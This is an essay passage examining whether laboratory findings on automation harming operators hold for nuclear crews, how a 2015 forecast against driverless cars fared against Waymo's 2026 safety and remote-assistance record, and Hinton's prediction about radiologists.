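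## Nuclear control rooms: whether a laboratory finding holds for professionals

The evidence for the lumberjack effect comes mainly from laboratory experiments, mostly with students. But when two researchers analysed data from licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator, they found no sign that more automation made the crews worse at handling a fault. Psychologists and engineers still disagree about whether the study counts against the effect or didn't test it. The answer also matters for the other laboratory findings that support the continuity view.

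### What the effect predicts

Christopher Wickens, who ran the early monitoring experiment with Colin Kessel, named the effect after trees because taller trees fall harder. In slides published by NASA, he adds that the harm is greatest at the first failure.

To test this, researchers need to rank machines by degree of automation. They divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, one system might point out abnormal symptoms, another suggest a diagnosis, a third recommend a treatment, and an automatic pump might deliver it. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within a stage. If one machine does more of the analysis and another does more of the action, researchers cannot rank them this way.

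Researchers then measure four quantities:

- *Routine performance* is how well the person and the machine do the job together while the automation works.
- *Failure performance* is how well the person copes when it stops working.
- *Workload* is the effort that the job demands of the person.
- *Situation awareness* is how well the person knows what state the system is in and where it is heading.

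As the degree of automation rises, the lumberjack effect predicts better routine performance and lower workload, but worse situation awareness and failure performance.

In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by result. They treated two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

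| Quantity | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Failure performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but only the benefit in routine work is clearly statistically significant. The other three were close to the usual significance threshold in one-tailed tests, which assume the direction in advance, and would not have reached it in two-tailed tests. Tau measures how consistently results follow the ranking, not how large the differences are, so an average of −0.34 could reflect a delay of two seconds or two minutes.

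The pattern was sharper in six experiments comparing machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose an action. The averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for failure performance. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in decisions. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured failure performance, which is very little support for such a specific recommendation.

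Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies control rooms at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, examined the other four in their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Two used military personnel on tasks outside or only partly within their expertise, one used air traffic controllers and one used airline pilots. Only two of these four experiments measured failure performance, and neither found a significant effect.

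Mica Endsley, who wrote the list of AI ironies, replied in 2024 that some of these studies were tiny, with six participants in one and three per condition in another. She also found trends in the predicted direction, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.16, which the meta-analysis had coded as ties. Her complaint is fair, but it applies to the whole meta-analysis, because its coding rule can record a tie either when there is no effect or when a study has too few participants to detect one. The four studies provide very little evidence about professionals either way.

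### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning had better data, from tests run in 2002 by the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. The project tested licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the workings of a whole plant. Nuclear operators follow written procedures step by step, and the project wanted to know what happened when a computer took over parts of that work. Eight three-person crews each worked under four conditions, ranging from manual procedures to a computerised system that could send commands to the plant.

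Each scenario had three phases:

1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system, which meant opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not go on to its next step. The operators were supposed to close a separate block valve.
2. A disturbance elsewhere, such as a leak or the loss of a cooling pump, brought the relief system into action again. Unless someone closed the block valve quickly, the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would fall fast.
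3. The reactor shut down automatically, the relief system operated once more, and the crew had to deal with the same stuck valve.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning reported that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on performance when the automation failed. They could not analyze routine performance because the original experimenters had not measured it.

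*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of 2018 conference slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, adds results from three related studies. An experiment in a French simulator found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but found no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. Judging by the reported statistics, it had only six participants, mostly engineers working alone. In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers picked out 17 moments when the operators had probably fallen out of the loop and had experts review each one. They did not find the expected decline in performance.

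Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems. That was a strong conclusion to draw from one main experiment and some weaker ones. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and defended the experiment again in 2024.

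### Did the automation fail?

The most important objection is that the procedure system at Halden kept working when the valve failed. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose the machine they rely on, or when it misleads them. To test for this effect, Wickens and colleagues would have wanted the procedure system to shut down, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical change in the relief system. More help from a working system might well make a crew better at managing faults, so the lack of any harm would not be surprising.

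Jamieson and Skraaning reply that this definition of failure is too narrow. The stuck valve kept the procedure system from proceeding, so the operators lost its support when they needed it. Endsley rejects most of their other arguments but agrees with this one, and she considers the stuck valve representative of many real automation failures.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation events to argue that researchers' definitions had been either too narrow or too broad. The narrow definition covers only faults inside the automation itself. The broad one, which they attribute to earlier work by Wickens and a colleague, covers any behaviour of the automation that the operator does not expect. They proposed three categories instead:

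- In an *elementary* failure, a function stops working because of a fault in the automation, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
- In a *systemic* failure, the automation depends on something else that goes wrong. A sensor feeds it false data, for example, or two automatic systems work against each other.
- In an *interaction breakdown*, the automation works but its design misleads the people using it, as with hidden mode changes.

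Under this scheme, the stuck valve is a systemic failure, and so are the false sensor readings on the 737 MAX. This is a serious problem for the narrow definition, which, read strictly, would also exclude Air France 447 because its autopilot disconnected as designed. Wickens and his co-authors cite aviation accident reports as a sign that the lumberjack effect exists outside the laboratory. If those accidents count as evidence for the effect, a stuck valve that halts an automated procedure should be allowed to count against it.

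But the systemic failure at Halden was fairly mild. The procedure system stopped and left the crew to find another solution. It didn't push the plant in the wrong direction, as MCAS pushed aircraft towards the ground, or tell the operators to do something harmful. The experiment is therefore some evidence about automation that stops because of a fault elsewhere, but hardly any about automation that keeps running but does the wrong thing.

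The journal that published the new categories invited responses and received fifteen. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, supported the wider view. They argued that operators care about what the automation does for them and will regard any loss of that support as a failure of the automation. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to go further and place failures within a whole system of people and machines. Skraaning and Jamieson resisted this, because a definition that includes every bad outcome gives an experimenter nothing specific to test. Their caution is sensible, since the claim that "people do worse when automation fails" is nearly a tautology if "fails" means that people did badly.

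### Awareness and the operators' opinions

The researchers measured the surprising rise in situation awareness with a questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight measurements of the plant had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators might also do well on the questionnaire just because they know the plant.

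Skraaning and Jamieson answer that nobody has a properly validated measure of awareness for process control, and that the meta-analysis also included indirect measures, such as operators' errors. They also wanted to avoid interrupting the crews. These are good reasons for using the questionnaire, but it still did not measure what operators knew when the valve stuck. The result should not count as evidence that automation improved awareness, because the experiment did not test that part of the prediction.

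The operators disliked the higher degrees of automation, reporting poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying in the loop. Both effects were strong, with the degree of automation accounting for 41% and 20%, respectively, of the variation that the analysis could assign. Wickens and colleagues accuse Jamieson and Skraaning of playing down evidence that did not suit them. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model predicts performance rather than opinions, and that unfamiliarity or a dislike of new equipment could explain the ratings.

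The operators' ratings are modest support for the lumberjack effect. Licensed operators know their work well, and they may have noticed a loss of control that caused no harm in these scenarios. But people can misjudge their own performance, as METR's experienced programmers did when they believed that AI tools had made them faster. The ratings are also a practical warning, since operators who feel shut out may stop using a system.

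### How much could eight crews show?

Wickens and colleagues also suspected that the experiment was too small to find an effect on failure performance. A simple calculation shows how large the effect would have had to be. Suppose that we measure how much longer each crew takes to close the block valve with the highest degree of automation than with the lowest. If *m* is the average of these differences, *s* their standard deviation and *n* the number of crews, the test statistic is

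*t* = *m* / (*s* / √*n*).

With eight crews, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires *t* to be above 2.36 or below −2.36, so the observed average has to be at least 2.36/√8, or 0.84, standard deviations from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be about 1.16 standard deviations. If *s* were 60 seconds, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a delay of 70 seconds. It would detect a delay of 30 seconds only about 23% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take 34 crews, or 102 operators. Testing for a trend across all four conditions would help somewhat, but eight crews would still not be a large sample.

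Opinions and awareness were easier to test because individual operators, about 22 of them judging by the statistics, filled in the questionnaires. This may partly explain why the results were significant for the questionnaires but not for the crews' performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the experiment may have been too weak to detect effects on response time and task performance. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.70 and a stated power of 94%. This is their best answer to any of the objections, and it makes a large effect on these measures unlikely. How small an effect it rules out depends on the effect size assumed in the power calculation. The lumberjack model does not supply one, and the meta-analysis predicts only a direction.

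Running more scenarios with the same crews also cannot solve a problem that Endsley raised. Every scenario involved a stuck relief valve, so the crews had probably stopped being surprised by the second or third scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson point out that they randomised the order and that some crews never worked out the solution, which answers the worry that every crew had learned it. But if the harm is greatest at the first failure, as Wickens holds, the most relevant data are the crews' eight first encounters with the fault, an average of two for each degree of automation.

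The last objection is that an experiment that doesn't measure routine performance can't test both sides of a trade-off. The French experiment partly addresses this, since it found a routine benefit and no harm when the automation failed, but it is weak evidence because it tested only six people working alone. The objection also matters less than the others, because few people doubt that automation helps when it works, and researchers don't need to measure that benefit to test whether automation hurts when it fails.

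### Can a single scale predict behaviour?

Jamieson and Skraaning think the problem extends beyond one experiment. Researchers have used levels of automation for decades to advise designers. The engineer David Kaber defended the levels as convenient and as the best guidance available, but he admitted that their predictions were imprecise and wanted finer scales. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that finer scales would need far more data on human performance than anyone is likely to collect, and that "faulty concepts" might be to blame.

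In a 1998 study at Halden, experts classified six scenarios by how much automation was involved. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to apply the scale themselves by reproducing that classification from records of which automatic devices had been active and for how long. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on how they combined the counts.

People in other industries had similar trouble. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system in ways that can't be ranked from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody had.

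All this supports the complaint by Bradshaw and his co-authors that a single number cannot describe a whole cockpit or plant. It weakens the case for the lumberjack effect much less, because that effect can be stated for one task and one machine. In the experiment with eight crews, the same procedure system did more of the same job from one condition to the next, so the conditions could be ranked clearly. A designer might reasonably stop using the ladder of automation levels and still worry about what happens when operators no longer choose the next step themselves.

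### Later tests with professionals

The newer evidence is limited. The nuclear engineer Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness. This fits the lumberjack pattern and contradicts the Halden result on awareness. Lower awareness is supposed to cause poor takeovers, but it can occur without them.

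Skraaning has since moved on to experiments designed around systemic failures. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024), he describes testing operators one at a time on a simulated small modular reactor to see how such failures affect safety and what might help. These experiments could address part of the objection about the stuck valve, since the trouble would come from the automation's own limits and conflicts. Testing individuals also makes it easier to recruit a larger sample, but it doesn't show how a crew would respond together.

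Papers still cite the laboratory finding without stating its limits. Johnson (2025), in a paper on human-centred industrial systems, cites the 2014 meta-analysis for "clear trade-offs" between benefits in routine operation and recovery from failure, although the evidence on professionals does not settle whether they face such trade-offs.

The Halden experiment is an even weaker guide to AI. Its procedure system followed steps that people had written and stopped visibly when a condition was not met. A language model advising an operator may instead give a plausible but wrong instruction, with no sign of the error. That situation is close to the test that Wickens and his colleagues said was missing, and neither the eight crews nor the French engineers faced it.

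### What would settle the dispute

The objections of Wickens and his colleagues suggest how to design a better experiment. Licensed crews would use a procedure system that sometimes recommends a wrong step, and researchers would test what the operators know about the plant before the error and how quickly they catch it. If enough crews did equally well at every degree of automation, defenders of the lumberjack effect would have to accept that it does not apply to this kind of work.

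They would also have to say beforehand how large an effect they expect. Endsley argues that the effect is probabilistic and depends on competing tasks, training and display design, so a few negative results cannot refute it. That is reasonable, but unless the expected size and conditions are stated, no number of negative results could refute it. The psychologist Shayne Loft has suggested Bayesian statistics, which can measure support for the absence of an effect as well as its presence, but these methods also require an assumption about the effect's size.

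Skraaning and Jamieson have said they would accept either experiments in realistic settings that show the predicted harm or a revised model that predicts when it will occur. A significant drop in failure performance among licensed crews, repeated in a second simulator, would meet the first condition. They could not easily dismiss that result as an artefact of using student volunteers.

Recruiting 34 crews for one experiment would be difficult, but researchers could start with novices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments with novices on control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. A study of wrong advice could do the same, using novices to estimate the size of the effect and operators to test whether it also occurs in trained people.

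## Driverless cars: a forecast made from forty years of examples

In October 2015 David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, published *Our Robots, Ourselves*, a book about robots in extreme environments. He argued that cars should not become fully driverless and that attempts to make them so would fail. He said he based this on "40 years' worth of examples" rather than on first principles. Companies now carry paying passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so his forecast is one of the few from the continuity view that anyone can check.

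### The examples

Mindell had helped build and pilot undersea robots that explored shipwrecks. According to MIT News' *Robots and us*, engineers expected for decades that such vehicles would become fully automatic. But better communications made full automation less useful, because a vehicle that could exchange even a little information with people on the surface did better work than one sweeping the sea floor alone.

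His second example was Apollo. The early plan was for the moon missions to fly automatically, with the astronauts as passengers. The astronauts objected and ended up handling many critical functions, including all six landings, with a computer that gave them finer control. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automated mainly because their computers were less advanced. He described the Mars rovers as mobile laboratories programmed by scientists on Earth, not as robot scientists. Airliners can land themselves in some conditions, but their pilots still constantly make small corrections and catch other people's mistakes.

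In all these fields engineers promised full autonomy, but the best machines still had a driver or pilot somewhere in the network. Mindell said that the book contained 30 to 40 examples and that human judgement had tempered autonomy in every one. He advised designers to aim for the "perfect five" on a ten-point scale of automation based on the work of the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan.

### What he predicted about Google

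Google was then developing a car that would do all the driving. Mindell called this "utopian autonomy" and thought it more brittle and less useful than automation built around a person. His forecast had several parts:

- The fully driverless model would not be the most successful one.
- Fully autonomous vehicles would appear in niches with controlled conditions, such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases.
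- Google's cars would have to identify every nearby object correctly, keep perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches.
- People would not be comfortable giving control of their driving to "a big, opaque corporation".

He also said there was no evidence that removing human judgement would make driving safer. That was correct in 2015, when driverless cars had not yet covered enough miles to tell. He gave no dates for his forecast, so a defender can always say it needs more time.

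### Forecasts with dates

In 2013 Nissan promised several affordable self-driving models by 2020. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services by 2021, and in April 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. None of these arrived on time. *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (Brooks, 2023) reproduces a chart of industry executives' predictions as of March 2017, and every prediction that had come due by the time of writing was wrong.

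Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, blamed the delay in driverless cars on an assumption that they would replace human drivers one for one on unchanged roads. Earlier changes in transport had brought new infrastructure, such as canals, railways and airports, and the driverless trains he had ridden ran on their own tracks. He thought driverless cars would have arrived much sooner if the roads had been equipped for them.

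On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions of his own, which he has reviewed every New Year's Day since. He predicted that a driverless taxi service with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours would come to a major US city no earlier than 2021. One that picked up and dropped off passengers wherever they liked, even within a restricted area, would come no earlier than 2032. The first date was about right, since Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The second was too late by most of a decade, since Waymo's passengers can already travel between almost any two addresses in its service areas. Brooks was a careful sceptic, but he still made a large error, in the opposite direction from the executives, who had promised too much too soon.

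### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened:

1. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.
2. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
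3. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid needless emergency stops.
4. The employee, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the employee's failure to watch the road, and thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. It also blamed Uber's safety management. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and it rarely checked whether that person was paying attention. Its engineers had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever their own software was driving.

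Bainbridge would have expected this from anyone who had to watch a machine that was nearly always right. The car had a person supervising it, and that person was the safeguard that failed, though the crash is often cited against driverless cars. Google's engineers had met the same problem five years earlier. They lent partly automated cars to employees, and cameras showed people putting on make-up, playing with their phones and, in one case, sleeping at motorway speed. The engineers gave up on handing control back to a driver and decided to build a car that needed no driver.

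Mindell and Google therefore agreed that people are poor passive monitors but drew opposite conclusions. Mindell concluded that drivers should be more involved, which is reasonable, but the partly automated cars that manufacturers actually sold tend to make them less involved. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, warns that supervising such systems is monotonous and mentally tiring, and that many drivers trust them too much. In 2024 it reported little evidence that the systems prevent crashes. Partial automation, at least as built so far, has not been the safe choice.

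### Miles and crashes in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A California regulator collects its own figures, so the evidence of demand does not come only from the company. There were 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, though nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

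Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers. Both are in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures start from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. Analysts then give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because some districts are more dangerous than others. For the first row, they also adjust for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which are 32% of the total by a federal estimate. This correction makes Waymo look slightly better. Without it, the human rate would be 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

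The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo counts 55 fewer than expected, and a 95% reduction means it had about three where human drivers would have had 58. It could easily have had six or eight by chance, but even nine would be a reduction of 84%. There are too few miles to compare deaths alone. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three in 271 million miles, and probably fewer on city streets.

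Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so an outside analysis is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when companies had to report even trivial contacts that a person would ignore. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and non-crashes, then kept only the 22% of the remaining 736 crashes that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Sixty-four of these involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as the reduction Waymo reported.

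Waymo's overall crash rate ranged from 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The comparison also requires a judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report. But real people often fail to report crashes that they should, which makes the human record look better than it is. A bigger limitation is that the crash reports and the mileage both come from Waymo, so only the analysis is independent.

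Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, has raised another objection. According to The Verge Today, the group found that 45% of the crashes Waymo reported involved no passengers, so there were fewer people in the car to hurt. This may well make the injury figures for people inside the car look better, but it cannot explain the figures for people outside it. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. The group also found that about 80% of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers. Perhaps the cars brake when others don't expect it. But one type of crash can also make up a larger share because other types have become less common, as with automation-related air crashes. Waymo's rear-end injury crashes were still 48% below the human benchmark, and its injury crashes at intersections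 were 96% below.

All of this evidence concerns Waymo. Its rivals publish no driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them. General Motors closed its robotaxi service, Cruise, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 and California suspended Cruise's permits. There is now strong evidence that a driverless car can be safer than the average driver, but we can infer very little from it about the safety of other companies' cars.

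### Closed lanes, floods and school buses

The same cars keep making mistakes that few human drivers would make. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended freeway trips in May 2026 because its cars handled construction zones badly, a day after it had stopped all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, where some cars had driven into flooded areas. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents involving closed freeway work zones and calls the resulting recall the fleet's sixth.

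Waymo changed the software and resumed freeway trips from late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused driverless freeway trips everywhere else. It then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for the closed-lane problem and one because the cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers reports that a software change had fixed the hand-signal problem before Waymo filed the recall, but the remedy so far for the closed-lane problem is to keep the cars off freeways. None of the closed-lane incidents caused an injury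 or collision.

Waymo's record with school buses is a worse sign. After its cars had passed buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing, Waymo said it had finished installing a fix in November 2025. A year later the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). One answer in Woods's mocking list of developers' answers, "Our next version will be better", fits this case rather well.

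When human drivers see cones, a police officer's gesture or water of unknown depth, they work out what other people intend or what the road is like underneath. Software trained on ordinary traffic may have seen few examples of these situations. The incidents support the claim that machines fail outside their design conditions, but these cars still injure far fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. Both can be true because such situations are rare and most of the mistakes did no damage.

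An average crash rate, however, doesn't show the risk of many cars failing together. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so one unusual event can cause many of them to fail at once, whereas a confused human driver blocks one lane. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage brought the cars under public scrutiny there.

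### What the remote staff do

When a Waymo car needs help with a situation, it sends a question to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these assistants answer specific requests and do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. The car can reject their advice. A separate team in the United States deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

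This ratio sets a rough upper limit on how much help the cars get. If each assistant deals with one car at a time, at most 70 of the 3,000 cars, or 2.3%, can be getting help at any moment. If only half the fleet is on the road, the limit is 4.7% of those cars. The real share is presumably lower, but outsiders cannot tell, because Waymo and six other companies refused to tell US Senator Edward Markey how often their staff step in. The report from his office, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, also found that about half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and that Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo told Markey that its staff had never moved a car remotely in US road operations, though in rare cases they could move one that had stopped (Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)).

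Remote staff can also introduce errors. The NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A remote assistant who is suddenly asked about a street in another city faces a version of Bainbridge's problem, because they must judge a situation they did not watch develop.

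The blackout that knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025 showed how much the cars depended on these people. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that answers were delayed, and cars stood still at intersections. Seventy people may be enough on an ordinary day, but a company needs enough for its worst day, when thousands of cars have the same problem at once.

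Other work has moved to people who never agreed to do it. A taxi driver can see that a passenger is only asleep, but in a robotaxi a sleeping passenger can lead to an emergency call and firefighters opening the door, as The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) reports. Waymo's depot workers clean up after passengers (Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*). Woods's point about substitution fully applies here, because software took over the driving and the rest of the driver's job went to assistants, cleaners and the fire department.

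### Which parts of the forecast came true

Mindell was wrong about the niches. Waymo's cars drive in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, which, unlike Disney World, are large cities with cyclists, roadworks and bad drivers. He was also wrong that driverless cars would have to be free of glitches. Waymo's software has plenty, but its cars still injure fewer people than human drivers do, because some human drivers are drunk, tired or distracted.

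Whether his main claim, that the driverless model would not be the most successful, holds up depends on how success is measured. He is still right if the measure is miles driven. Waymo's cars account for fewer than one in 10,000 of the miles Americans drive, while carmakers have sold millions of cars with driver assistance. But the driverless model is ahead on safety, and it has removed the driver, which he had said no field had managed in 40 years.

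He was half right about public acceptance. Hundreds of thousands of people a week pay to hand control to a big corporation, but regulators and some city governments have grown more hostile as the fleet has grown. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that such cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to be accepted. If so, a good average safety record will not be enough, and each car filmed in a construction zone will damage public acceptance out of proportion to any injuries it causes.

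He was most clearly right about the network, since no company has yet put a car on public roads that can do without people altogether. The arrangement is fairly close to the undersea example, in which vehicles do most of the work alone and are more effective with a little communication. If he had predicted an empty driver's seat and a busy support centre, his forecast would look accurate on the same evidence.

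### Can "a human somewhere in the system" be wrong?

This success was nearly guaranteed. People design, repair and clean every machine, so a loose enough version of the claim would be true of a dishwasher. It would still be true if Waymo ran a million cars with a single person on call. Because the claim fits both that company and one with a driver in every car, an airline or a taxi driver can't learn from it what to expect.

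Narrower versions of the claim can be proved wrong, and one already has been. Waymo's service refutes the claim that someone must be ready to prevent a crash, because its assistants do not monitor the cars and usually could not act in time. The claim that someone must be available when a car gets stuck has held so far, partly for legal reasons. California requires companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*), so some people would have to stay on duty even if the cars never needed advice. This requirement fits Bainbridge's view that the public will insist on a human presence, but it is not evidence that the machines need one.

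The forecast would be more useful if it stated an amount. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and in February Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, so remote assistance took roughly 2,900 hours per million miles. A driver averaging 20 miles per hour would need 50,000 hours to cover the same distance. On these figures, remote assistance takes about 6% as many hours as the driving it replaced, leaving out depots, mapping and engineering. Someone who believes in a lasting human role could predict that this share will level off, while a forecast of a break from the historical pattern could be that it will keep falling. The fleet has grown by half since February, so a new count of the staff on duty would already provide some evidence. Published figures on how often cars request help would be better evidence.

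### Why the examples misled

Mindell's cases share features that a taxi lacks and that help explain why people stayed. The first is that a research ship, a moon landing or a Mars mission costs so much that removing the operator would save relatively little. In a taxi, the driver is one of the largest costs, so companies had reason to spend billions of dollars on eliminating that one job.

Waymo's cars also drive the same streets millions of times, which gives engineers the repetition that learning systems need, whereas Apollo landed on the moon only six times. Explorers spend most of their effort on the unexpected because they go where nobody has been, while a taxi meets it only occasionally. A car in difficulty can usually stop, although stopping on a freeway is dangerous. A lander running out of fuel cannot, and neither can an airliner, whose pilots have to deal with whatever happens until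 they reach a runway.

Communication links affect how many vehicles one person can help. Under water, links are slow and narrow, and on Mars a signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to arrive, so one team typically looks after one vehicle. Cars in cities can use fast mobile networks. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, which makes it practical for one person to help dozens of cars. Earlier fleets had only one or two vehicles, so nobody had a reason to try this.

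The choice of cases also mattered, because all of them were fields where people had stayed. Lifts lost their operators in the middle of the twentieth century, and the driverless trains that Brooks rode were running long before 2015. Both were examples of full automation in ordinary public use, although Mindell could have said that they proved his point about controlled conditions, since they run in shafts or on separate tracks. They also share the taxi's economics, with many identical trips and a wage to save on each.

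One of his examples, the Mars rover, has since become more automated. NASA's Perseverance already chose much of its own path, and its onboard software evaluated 88% of the distance it drove in its first Martian year. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude models to plan two drives, of 210 and 246 metres. Human planners had done this work for decades by studying images from orbit and marking waypoints around sand and rocks. The engineers tested the AI's commands on a simulated rover and made small changes before sending them.

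The two drives were only a demonstration, and people still chose the scientific goals and approved the route. The rover remains an example of a human in the network, but the human's part has shrunk from planning the drive to checking a plan. NASA has only one rover at stake and no mechanic who can reach it, so it has good reason to keep paying for that check, however good the planner becomes. A taxi company with thousands of replaceable cars will drop a check as soon as it costs more than the mistakes it prevents, if regulators allow it.

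## Medical imaging: the predicted replacement of radiologists

In 2016, a year after Mindell predicted that cars would keep their drivers, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Both limits have passed, and American hospitals are struggling to find enough radiologists.

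The economist Joshua Gans was in the room and remembers that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over reading scans, from the advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, who may legally sign a report and how many scans patients will want, which Hinton knew much less about.

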